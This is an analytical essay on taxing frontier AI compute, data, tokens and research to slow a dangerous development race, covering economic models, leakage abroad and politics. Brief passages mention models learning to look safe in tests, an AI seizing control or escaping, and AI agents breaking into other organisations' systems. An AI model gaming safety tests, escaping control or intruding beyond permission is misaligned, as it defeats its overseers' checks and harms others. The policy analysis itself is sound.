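In most of these models, developers in a race can go faster, or take less care, than they would all prefer. A flat tax on profits seems to do little to prevent this. It has no effect in Gan's model, and none in Jensen and colleagues' example if developers can deduct the cost of compute.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the same answer using a quite different model. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady pace. If either company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, and safety advances at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is the same however far ahead of safety they are, there are two cutoffs:

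(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cutoff, the companies can't keep to a safe pace. Above the higher one, racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival doesn't. Between the two, the companies may keep to a safe pace or race at full speed, depending on what each expects the other to do. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

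A flat tax on profits doesn't change either cutoff. A progressive tax, which takes a larger share as profits grow, would lower both. Suppose a company that doubles its profit before tax has only 74% more after tax. This has the same effect as reducing α and β by a fifth, which lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. At a risk of 0.9, the companies could end up racing without the tax, but with it only the safe pace is stable. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it can't show whether the tax would lead companies to cut safety research, because safety in the model improves at the same rate whatever they do.

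Secrecy can prevent this kind of cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is between the cutoffs, companies can keep to a safe pace only if each discovers fairly soon that the other has sped up. A company that can hide a more capable model for long enough gains more by cheating than it loses when its rival finds out. Taxing frontier training would require officials to measure that training, and publishing the measurements might help as much as the tax.

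### Where they disagree

The tax on the winner's prize looks much less reliable in other models. In Jensen and colleagues' model, taking half the prize has the same effect as doubling the price of compute, if developers can't deduct their compute spending. In the example with θ at 0.5, the tax would therefore raise the chance of disaster from 19% to 21.1%. Developers do safety research partly because they would lose the prize in a disaster, so they do less of it when the prize is smaller. Gan's model leaves this effect out because it holds safety research fixed.

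They also disagree about whether greater danger makes companies more careful. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies become more careful once the risk to their own profits is high enough, while companies in the "suicide region" race even when everyone could die. A penalty would matter most in the second case, because the companies would not stop by themselves.

A heavy tax might drive some developers out of the race, but models disagree about whether having fewer competitors is safer. In Gan's example, the risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the same resources among more companies increases the danger, because each puts a larger share into speed. But in Polborn's earlier model (2025), adding competitors beyond two makes everyone less reckless. In that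 model, the most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity are stable, so a penalty that didn't affect that competitor would achieve little.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by a single company. They find that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work. In Gan's main example, rivals slow down only when the restraint is large.

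Their result about resources is the most relevant to a compute tax. Giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. In a small industry, it can also make AI safer, because companies have enough for both speed and safety, but above a critical number of companies it makes a catastrophe more likely. A compute tax on an industry with only a few developers might therefore delay advanced AI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggests limiting the number of competitors while giving the remaining ones more support.

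## Whether the thing taxed tracks the danger

A compute tax falls on everyone who uses compute, including people whose work could never cause a catastrophe. Tax officials can't measure the probability of a catastrophe, so they have to tax something they can measure, and companies will reduce that in the cheapest way they can find. Faivre and Cen point out that when a tax pushes a company towards a substitute, this helps only if the substitute does less harm overall, and not if the harm just moves outside the tax base.

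### Training compute

Governments already use training compute as a rough guide to danger. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, mention the examples of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is a reasonable guide because developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more of it.

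The owners of large data centres could measure the computing to be taxed, since they already record how much their customers use and whether it goes into training models or running them. But a developer with its own data centres would have to report on itself, and a sales tax on data-centre compute would encourage large companies to build their own centres. To avoid this, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing each unit of compute used, including a company's use of its own machines.

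A company can pay less tax by training fewer or smaller models, which probably lowers the risk. But it can also train a smaller model and let it reason for longer before it answers, which shifts some of the computing to after training. If the tax covers only training, the company gets back some of the lost capability without paying tax on it. Taxing all compute would prevent this, but it would also charge every hospital and bank that uses a model.

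Companies can also avoid a tax that starts at a threshold. If a company owes $1 billion for a run of 10²⁶ operations and nothing for a slightly smaller one, it will stop just short of the line and lose almost no capability. Officials can prevent this by taxing only the operations above the threshold, so that a company owes very little for a run 1% over it. A company might also train a large model in several pieces and combine them afterwards, as one reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal suggested. The reply was that a model probably has to be large during training to learn complicated tasks. Either way, officials could add together all the training that went into one product.

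Faivre and Cen also warn that a tax on every kind of training would discourage companies from adapting existing models to their own needs. Developers also use this sort of further training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so the tax would make that more expensive.

### Doing more with less compute

The biggest weakness of a compute tax is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples each year, training the same model will take a ninth of the compute in two years. A $1 billion tax on the training run would then fall to about $111 million, although the model would be just as dangerous.

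Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table shows how each of these rates, if it continued, would affect the $1 billion tax.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Tax after two years |
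|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 30% | $305 million |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 12.5% | $125 million |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6% | $36 million |

To keep the tax on a given capability constant, officials would have to raise the rate per operation as fast as efficiency improved, which in the first example means tripling it every year. They would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, but developers have good reasons to keep their best methods secret.

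How much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. The leading developers mostly use better methods to train more capable models rather than to train last year's model more cheaply, so they would keep paying the tax. If the danger comes mainly from the first model to reach a new level, a compute tax still falls on the right companies. But if any model that can help design a virus is dangerous, better methods weaken the tax while letting more companies train such a model.

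A compute tax might also speed up the search for efficient methods, especially if it does little to reduce compute use. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute, so a method that saves 10% is worth $100 million to it, and a tax then doubles the price. If the company's price elasticity of demand is −0.5, it uses 29% less compute, but its bill rises to $1.41 billion and the method is now worth $141 million. At −1, the bill and the value of the method stay the same. At −2, the bill halves and the method is worth only $50 million.

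The short-run elasticities from studies of whole countries were between −0.1 and −0.5, so a tax would probably increase the reward for efficiency at first. The effect may be small, because developers already have strong reasons to use their chips well and need compute to test new methods. It is still worrying, because while expensive petrol can lead to engines that burn less fuel on the same journey, expensive compute can lead to training methods that let every chip in the world produce a more capable model. Those methods would remain available if the government later dropped the tax.

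### Training data

A lecturer quoted by Marquette Today counts a data tax among the major proposals for taxing AI that go back 15 years or more. Sammet and Wale designed their data tax specifically to slow progress towards AI with general human-level abilities. They rejected a flat fee per byte because it would make harmless work very expensive. For example, finding the most common English words on the internet requires processing an enormous amount of text, and research on medical images and genes also uses huge datasets.

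Their solution, in *Data Taxation*, is to multiply the amount of data by the size of the model:

fee = P × D × γ − allowance (or zero, if this is negative)

tax = fee for the finished model − fee for the model it started from

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of bytes of training data so far, and γ is a rate that depends on the type of data. The allowance exempts small projects. Subtracting the earlier fee means a company that builds on an existing model pays only for what it adds.

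Sammet and Wale work out a rate by supposing that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text should owe $1 billion, about 200 times what the training run cost. With no allowance, γ comes to $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each parameter and byte. They then apply the same rate to a model that detects skin cancer, which has 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images:

175 billion × 45 trillion × 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ = $1 billion

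800,000 × 7.2 billion × 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ = $0.73

The formula separates these two well. If the developer trained the larger model on another 4.5 terabytes, it would owe another $100 million. Splitting the new data into ten batches wouldn't reduce the total, because each would add $10 million.

The 45-terabyte figure looks wrong, however. Faivre and Cen say GPT-3 trained on about 240 billion distinct tokens, which is about one terabyte at roughly four bytes each. The larger figure seems to describe the text OpenAI collected before it discarded most of it. At the proposed rate, one terabyte would bring in about $22 million, not $1 billion. A law would have to state exactly which bytes are taxed and whether a company pays again for reusing the same text.

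The formula is also closer to a compute tax than its name suggests. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token, so multiplying parameters by data gives a number proportional to that estimate. A company could lower its tax by choosing better text or training a smaller model, but the risk would be the same if the result was just as capable. It could also train a model by trial and error on problems the company set itself. Much of the compute in such training goes into the model's own attempts, which officials would miss if they counted only data from outside.

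Sammet and Wale considered a formula that rises more steeply with size, so that the fee would be almost nothing for small models and unaffordable for the largest. They preferred the simple formula because it would work better after an unexpected discovery. Suppose the fee for a dangerous model is $1 trillion, and then somebody discovers how to build it with half the parameters. Under the simple formula, the fee would still be $500 billion, which nobody could pay. Under a steeper one, it might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million.

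They would enforce the tax by requiring data centres to log which models ran on their chips and how much data passed through, and by heavily penalising anyone who deleted the logs. They also anticipated that a company might change one parameter of a trained model and call it new, so their rule counts a model as new only if its parameters start out random or all the same.

### Tokens sold

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the tokens a model processes for paying customers, collected as a percentage of the price. They want it to protect government revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers. A developer that sells 10 trillion tokens at $10 per million would earn $100 million and owe $10 million under a 10% tax.

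Developers could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they processed. The company that supplies the computing would therefore check the numbers in up to three stages:

1. It compares the developer's report with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses. A developer that reports 200 tokens for a task that normally takes 1,000 pays for 1,000.
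3. If that fails too, the law requires the developer to show outside auditors how the model produced its answers.

Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet made the first two stages reliable. The same text can be divided into tokens in several valid ways, a developer can secretly substitute a cheaper model, and many models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. For now, auditors would have to rely on the third stage, which developers will resist because it exposes trade secrets. The checks are also weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because the auditor and the taxpayer are then the same company.

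Even with perfect audits, this wouldn't be a good tax on dangerous research. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a business that bought tokens to do AI research would be exempt. A developer that runs its own model on its own research makes no sale, and could process another 10 trillion tokens without owing anything. So the tax will miss more research as developers hand more of it to their own models.

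The tax could even increase internal research. Suppose an hour on a chip earns a developer $5 from customers or produces research worth $4.80. If a 10% tax leaves the developer only $4.50 from customers, it will do the research instead. The AI Futures Project's compute floors would do the opposite, by making developers use most of their compute to serve customers.

Irwin and colleagues recognise that companies could avoid the token tax by running openly available models on their own machines, and suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. The same tools could reveal a frontier developer's internal use, but the government would then be taxing compute rather than sales. They rate the token tax as a low risk to innovation and a tax on operations as a high one. This favours the token tax for their purpose, but it is a reason to choose the tax on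 operations if the aim is to reduce dangerous research.

### Research spending and the safety exemption

A tax on research spending would be easy to introduce because companies already report this spending to claim tax credits. But the cost of research is a poor measure of its danger. A small team might discover a cheap training method that makes every later model more capable, while a much larger team spends billions on a harmless problem. Spending can also fall when AI takes over the work. If a company replaces 100 researchers who cost $1 million each with AI agents that cost $10 million in total, its spending and its tax fall by 90% while the research continues.

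Much AI research improves both safety and capability, which makes it hard to improve the tax by exempting safety research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it a more useful product and less likely to do something its user didn't want. Studying how a model works internally may reveal a hidden flaw, or a way to make the next model more efficient. Testing whether a model can help with a biological weapon involves getting the best performance out of it, which is also how companies improve their products.

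Suppose a developer spends $9 billion on capability research and $1 billion on safety research, and the government taxes only the capability research, at 20%. If the developer reclassifies $2 billion of mixed projects as safety research, it saves $400 million in tax and appears to triple its safety budget, though its staff do the same work as before.

The AI Futures Project proposes to address relabelling by making companies publish their safety research, but some real safety findings are too dangerous to publish. Officials could instead exempt all work on finished models, which would cover a lot of safety research. That was a fairly good dividing line when finished models mainly answered questions, but a finished model can now help design its successor.

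Faivre and Cen worry that companies will relabel AI work as something else, or split into several firms to escape a definition. One of their suggestions is to tax any company that advertises an AI product on everything its data centres do. This would work unusually well for taxing frontier developers, because they have to advertise, and it would cover their internal research. The drawback is that the tax would also fall on safety research.

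### Measured misalignment

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a tax based on how an AI behaves:

T = R × M

T is the tax, and R is the revenue from the AI, used as a proxy for its influence on the world. M measures misalignment, or how far the AI's effects depart from what people want, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tax rises from nothing when M is 0 to all of the revenue when M is 1. If an AI earns $10 billion and has an M of 0.2, its developer owes $2 billion and could save $1 billion by reducing M to 0.1.

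If anyone could measure M accurately, this tax would give developers a better incentive than any of the others, because they would pay less by making the AI do what people want. Konya and colleagues would measure M by predicting the effects of the AI's actions and comparing them with a table of humanity's wishes, with a row for each person and a column for each possible feature of the future. A representative sample from every country would vote on some of the entries, and a computer model would predict the rest.

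No such record exists. If it did, someone would still have to decide how to combine the conflicting wishes of billions of people, and Konya and colleagues leave that choice open. They also list calculating alignment as an unsolved problem. It depends on predicting the effects of an AI's actions, which is hardest for the most capable AI. In one of their designs, a language model predicts the effects of its own answers and judges whether people would want them. If a tax used this design, the taxed company's own model would in effect calculate how much the company owed.

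M could also be close to zero for a very dangerous AI. An AI that does exactly what people want on every ordinary day, but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seizing control, would get a nearly perfect score based on its everyday behaviour. Revenue is a poor guide to danger too, since a model that a developer gives away or uses only for its own research may earn nothing and so owe nothing. Konya and colleagues don't apply the formula to AI far beyond human abilities, because the harm from a misaligned one might have no limit.

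For now, a government could use a simpler test score. Faivre and Cen discuss tax exemptions for AI systems that perform well on public benchmarks, but they think officials would have to keep changing the tests, because companies would otherwise learn to pass them without reducing the underlying risk. For catastrophic risks, this would be worse than a wasted exemption, since a model that learns to look safe in tests is harder to catch than one that was never rewarded for looking safe.

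### Harm before the tax is due

Companies usually pay tax months after the activity being taxed. Suppose a developer trains a model in February, loses control of it in May and owes tax on the training run the following April. Critics of AI taxes object that the damage would already be done by then, and that a tax bill can't restrain an escaped AI.

The best reply is that the prospect of the tax should make the company cancel a dangerous run, so that no dangerous model exists to escape. This depends on the company believing it will have to pay. A board might expect the model either to ruin the company or to make it too powerful for any government to tax, and in either case a later tax bill would do little to deter the board.

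The government should therefore collect the tax before a run starts. A developer could declare the run's planned size and pay the tax on it, and the data centre would supply only as much compute as the payment covered. A frontier run takes long enough for officials to check.

Collecting a tax before a training run makes it harder to base the tax on danger. Officials can know how much compute and data a company plans to use, but these are only loosely related to the danger. They can test what the model can do only after at least some of the training, when it may already be dangerous. They could take a large deposit based on compute and refund part of it after good test results, but the refund would give developers another reason to train models to pass the tests.

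Payment in advance also works only when there is a distinct training run to pay for. If a developer sets thousands of copies of a finished model to work on AI research, no new run takes place until they have found something worth training. To charge for that work beforehand, the government would have to tax the compute that runs the copies and distinguish them from copies answering customers' questions in the same building.

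## Whether research moves elsewhere and whether a penalty would last

Even a charge perfectly matched to the danger would achieve little if developers could do the same work somewhere without it. Economists have studied this kind of movement most closely between American states, where a company can avoid a state tax without leaving the country.

### Research that moves between states

By 2006, 32 US states offered tax credits for research. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* used changes in these credits and in corporate tax rates between 1981 and 2004 to estimate how the cost of research affects where companies do it. A 1% rise in the cost of research in a state eventually reduced the amount companies did there by about 2.5%, while a 1% rise in other states increased it by about the same amount. If every state raised the cost equally, the two effects would cancel and the national total would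 hardly change.

This cancellation is uncertain. Wilson's most cautious estimates, which adjust for anything that affected all states in the same year, such as a recession, are very imprecise. One of them gives a national elasticity of 1.1, with a 95% range from about −2.2 to 4.5, so national research might fall a lot or even rise. He gets a precise figure near zero only when he replaces the yearly adjustments with a steady trend and national GDP. Even then, the range extends down to about −0.4, which is close to some short-run estimates from whole countries.

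Taxes can also make inventors move. In *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) tracked how people who had patented in the United States since 1920 responded to the share of income left after tax. The estimated elasticities for corporate tax range from 1.3 to 2.8. At an elasticity of 2, a state would lose about 19% of its patents if it raised its corporate tax so that companies kept 72% of their profits instead of 80%, a fall of 10%. Most of this effect came from inventors changing states, which needn't reduce the national total. Higher personal taxes also drove inventors out, but they reduced the number of patents inventors produced too.

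Few people may move even when the elasticity is large. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) studies "star scientists", the 5% of inventors with the most patents. When the share of income they could keep after tax rose by 1% in one state relative to another, the net flow of scientists to that state from the other rose by 1.8%. But few scientists move in any year, so such a change increases the number in a state by only about 0.4% a year. On these estimates, New York gained about three star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, which over a decade would add 2.6% to the number it had.

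### Research that moves between countries

An American tax on frontier research would cover every state, so movement abroad matters more than movement between states. Knoll, Riedel and colleagues studied multinational companies in Europe from 2000 to 2012 (*Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives*, 2021). To measure research, they counted patents by where the inventors worked and gave more weight to important ones. They compared subsidiaries in the same country whose parent companies faced different tax changes elsewhere, which removes the effect of nationwide changes.

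A 1% rise in the cost of research in one country reduced a company's research there by about 1%. A similar rise at the company's other locations increased its research in that country by about as much. Knoll and colleagues can't rule out that the company's total research worldwide stayed the same.

If this is right, the elasticities used earlier overstate how much a tax would reduce total research. In a study of a single country, research that moves abroad looks the same as research that stopped. If the long-run elasticity near −1 mostly reflects research moving abroad, a tax in one country reduces the world's research by much less than it reduces that country's. An ordinary tax levied by every country might not reduce the world's research much more, because companies with nowhere cheaper to go would mostly pay it.

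The result covers only companies with research in several countries, and a company with a single laboratory can't shift work as easily. Earlier studies also disagree about how much research moves. In *The Hidden Costs of Foreign R&D Amortization*, a Tax Foundation paper, Ashraf and Cole argue that research abroad usually adds to research at home rather than replacing it. For example, a company might adapt an American product to a foreign language or payment system. On that view, a tax that reduced American research would reduce some foreign research too. The Tax Foundation is a think tank that opposes the tax penalty on foreign research.

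A company that trains a model in Norway doesn't need to train it again in Virginia, so adapting a product is a poor comparison for a large training run. The company's researchers don't have to live near the chips either. Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, which shows that a company can do frontier work with machines in another country. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on electricity or water to push some computation offshore for the same reason.

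The researchers themselves are probably harder to move. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015) looked at the top 1% of inventors in eight rich countries. It found that a 10% fall in the share of income they could keep reduced the number working in their home country by about 0.3% and the number of foreigners by about 10%. The response of foreigners could matter for AI, because more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But a tax on training runs doesn't directly reduce anybody's salary, and researchers have little reason to leave California if they can use chips in other countries from there.

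### How leakage changes the risk

Suppose a tax removes 100 units of research from the United States and 60 reappear elsewhere. The world total falls by 40. If each unit is equally dangerous everywhere, the risk falls too. If each relocated unit is twice as dangerous, the 60 units carry as much risk as 120 American ones, so the tax increases the total risk.

More generally, if a share L of the lost research reappears and each unit of it is k times as dangerous as before, the risk rises when

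k × L > 1

| Share of the lost research that reappears | How dangerous it must be, per unit, before total risk rises |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 5 times as dangerous |
| 40% | More than 2.5 times |
| 60% | More than 1.7 times |
| 80% | More than 1.25 times |
| 100% | Any more dangerous at all |

There is a case that k is above one. Most leading Chinese companies publish their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw a model after that. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described an experiment in which one of these models, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

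But American developers may not be careful. Agents from OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, and Anthropic and Google have both disclosed that their models got into other organisations' systems during testing. Nobody has measured k, and it could be below one for research that moved to a country with stricter rules.

### How soon rivals would catch up

Research can shift abroad even if no company moves. If a tax slows American developers, foreign rivals may gain their customers and investors and eventually build the dangerous models first. How soon the rivals could do this depends on how far behind they are.

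The latest estimates range from about four to nine months, though they don't all measure the same gap. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI puts the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that the Chinese gap could grow to nine months.

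In October, the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead over China at only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). However, a small gap in scores can still take months to close, and only three of the top 15 models on that benchmark were Chinese.

Suppose a rival is six and a half months behind, and both sides would otherwise advance at the same steady pace. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in six and a half months. If the leader only slows down, it takes longer:

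months to catch up = 6.5 ÷ (1 − share of its old speed that the leader keeps)

At half speed, the leader would lose its lead after 13 months. The table uses the elasticities from the section on research costs, along with Gan's assumption that speed rises with the square root of research compute.

| American policy | American speed | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% tax, elasticity of −0.5 | 98% | About 23 years |
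| Tax that doubles the cost, elasticity of −0.5 | 84% | About 3.4 years |
| Tax that doubles the cost, elasticity of −1 | 71% | About 22 months |
| Full stop | 0% | 6.5 months |

The fear that China will catch up is therefore a weak objection to a modest tax, which would barely affect the race. It is a much better objection to a charge of $34 billion on each dangerous run, which would stop American frontier development altogether. Such a charge might give the world about six months before Chinese developers reached the same point.

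A penalty could gain somewhat more than six and a half months, because Chinese developers depend partly on American progress. They are widely believed to use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one, though several deny it. If American models stopped improving, rivals would have nothing better to copy. The estimate also assumes that Chinese developers could keep getting chips.

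### What could keep research from moving

Controlling chips is the most promising way to limit leakage, since frontier training needs many of them and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and Chinese developers still rely on American chips.

Recent experience suggests that governments can close some of the gaps. Tom's Hardware reported that data centres in Asia had spare capacity after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly postponed releases because it could not get enough computing power. This is good evidence that some of the rented computing power had no easy substitute. The effect may not last, because DeepSeek is adapting its models to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Bloomberg Intelligence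 also credits China's recent gains partly to better use of domestic hardware, and doubts that American export restrictions are achieving their purpose.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the United States could not tax the chips it sends abroad. It would have to combine a tax on American buyers with limits on foreign sales.

A government could also tax a model according to where the company sells it, so that moving the data centre would not reduce its tax. Moretti and Wilson provide some support for this approach. They found that corporate taxes had no effect on where star scientists moved in states that tax a company's profits according to how much it sells there, regardless of how many people it employs there.

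For AI, this would mean a border charge on foreign-trained models equal to the tax on domestic ones. The European Union already charges importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit when they make steel and cement. But a company can avoid a border charge by giving up the market. The company in the first section's example spends $1 billion on a training run and earns $3 billion. If 40% of those earnings came from American customers, it could train the model abroad, stay out of the United States and still make $800 million before counting its own losses in a disaster. No border charge could cost it more than the $1.2 billion it earned from Americans, so even a $30 billion charge would keep the model out of the United States without stopping the company from training it.

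Countries could impose a larger cost by acting together, because a company would have more sales to lose. But a border charge depends on sales, so it would still not apply to a model that its developer used only for more research.

American tax law already discourages companies from moving research abroad, for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies must spread their deductions for foreign research over 15 years, which, at an interest rate of 7%, cuts the value of the tax saving on $100 of research from $21 to about $13.20. Other things being equal, that research therefore costs a profitable company about $7.80 more after tax if done abroad, so a charge of less than about 8% on domestic research wouldn't make moving worthwhile. The rule gives a company with no taxable profits much less reason to stay.

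Charging American companies for research anywhere in the world would be stricter, but it would give owners a reason to move the whole company abroad. Ashraf and Cole warn that harsh treatment of foreign research discourages companies from being American and makes American companies weaker bidders for foreign research firms. Similarly, a foreign buyer that owed no charge could outbid an American one for a promising AI start-up.

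### Offering China a deal

An agreement with China would remove the most obvious place for the research to go. The Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes "trade throttling for pacing", in which the United States would stop restricting China's access to chips and, in return, both countries would slow frontier development. Despite the name, the proposal does not include tariffs.

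LawAI argues that if the restrictions continued, China could put its effort into better algorithms, which make up for a shortage of chips, and might use AI to find them. If China agreed to a ban on automated AI research while still short of chips, it would give up its best chance of catching up and get nothing in return, so it would do better to refuse. LawAI also fears that a China facing permanent American military superiority might consider attacking Taiwan's chip factories.

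LawAI would therefore offer China access to the world's supply of chips on equal terms. The precedent is the US-Soviet treaties that gave each side roughly the same number of nuclear weapons. LawAI would keep the restrictions until there is a deal, because lifting them is what America has to offer in return.

The argument explains well why China might reject a deal that left it permanently behind, but supplying China with chips would be a serious risk for the United States. If China took the chips and then secretly broke the agreement, the United States would have given up much of its lead and slowed its own developers. Inspectors would need to detect a forbidden project quickly, and the United States would then need to be able to cut off further chips, although China would keep those it already had.

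Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours both restricting Chinese AI and negotiating with China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows, so they should make the lead as large as possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If the goal is always a larger lead, a penalty at home will never become acceptable. A government that wanted to use its lead to improve safety would have to decide in advance how many months of that lead it was willing to give up.

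### Getting a penalty through Congress

Faivre and Cen think an AI tax would be easier to pass in the United States than many other AI rules when the parties are deadlocked, because Congress can pass tax and spending laws by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Most other bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster.

Senators can strike a provision from a budget reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to some other purpose. A 10% tax on compute would raise billions, so it should survive. A licence for large training runs probably would not, and a very high tax might not either. If a $34 billion charge on a training run deterred every company from carrying it out, the charge would raise nothing, and opponents could reasonably call it a ban. The taxes most likely to get through Congress are therefore the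 ones that leave most research in place.

Sanders and Casar are sponsoring a harsher proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pace American development in line with international agreements. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that it would punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what Sanders calls a "corporate death penalty". Those penalties could deter a company worth far less than the harm it might do. But they are not taxes, so the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate.

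The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Besides internal controls and outside audits, it covers a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it sets no penalties and no court can enforce it.

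A company that broke the accord would lose some reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill, which is a small deterrent when the potential gain is worth many billions. The accord could still help enforce a later tax, because auditors already working inside the companies might be able to check how much each company owes.

### Whether a penalty would last

The same simple majority that passes a tax can repeal it. Congress used reconciliation in 2017 to pass the law that made companies spread out their research deductions, and again in 2025 to restore immediate deductions for domestic research. The 2017 rule, which cost companies more, applied to domestic research for only three tax years. Virginia's electricity tax will expire in 2028 unless the state renews it.

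States exempted data centre equipment from sales tax to attract investment, but such a policy can change quickly once it becomes expensive. Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in 2026, according to TechRadar. It cost $1.6 billion, nearly 12 times as much and just over 5% of the state's tax revenue. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, paused new applications.

Other states made similar mistakes. Virginia predicted a cost of $57 million in 2021 and Georgia just under $500 million in 2025, but each has since lost almost $2 billion. Texas has lost just over $1 billion.

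Ohio's state sales tax is 5.75%, so a new data centre without the exemption would pay at least that much more for taxable equipment. If Ohio acted alone, Wilson's results suggest that much of the investment would go to other states. If most states with large data-centre industries ended their exemptions together, companies would have fewer places to avoid the tax. But Ohio's governor acted after the state lost money, and a state short of money has no particular reason to stop at the rate that makes AI safest.

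A government can also come to depend on the revenue from a tax. Suppose companies would spend $100 billion a year on research without a tax, and every ten percentage points of tax cuts that by $10 billion. A 50% tax would halve research and raise $25 billion a year, more than any other rate. A 90% tax would cut research to $10 billion but raise only $9 billion. If the evidence of danger grew, a government that had already committed the $25 billion to schools or pensions would have to find $16 billion elsewhere before it could raise the rate to 90%. It could avoid this by spending the money on one-off projects, or on inspectors, since it would need fewer of them as research fell.

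Public ownership creates a similar conflict. Under Sanders's plan for a public stake in AI companies, the commission that held the shares could vote to slow development, but voters who expected more than $1,000 a year in dividends might object.

The companies that pay the tax would also have much more reason to fight it than any one citizen would have to defend it. A 10% tax on research would cost Meta about $5.7 billion a year, on the figures given earlier. Meta could spend $100 million on lobbying and come out ahead if that raised its chance of avoiding one year's tax by just 2 percentage points. A citizen who gains $100 worth of safety from the tax won't spend much time writing to Congress to defend it. A visible accident could change this balance for a while, but companies would still be lobbying after most people had stopped paying attention.

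A developer that expects a tax on training to end in two years may postpone its largest runs and keep buying chips to serve customers. It would have 16 times as much compute when the tax ended if compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes. It could then train the postponed models, and far larger ones, in quick succession. The delay would still help if safety researchers used the two years well, but the jump afterwards could leave them little time to test each new model. A tax on chips would make the jump smaller, since companies would have fewer chips when it ended.
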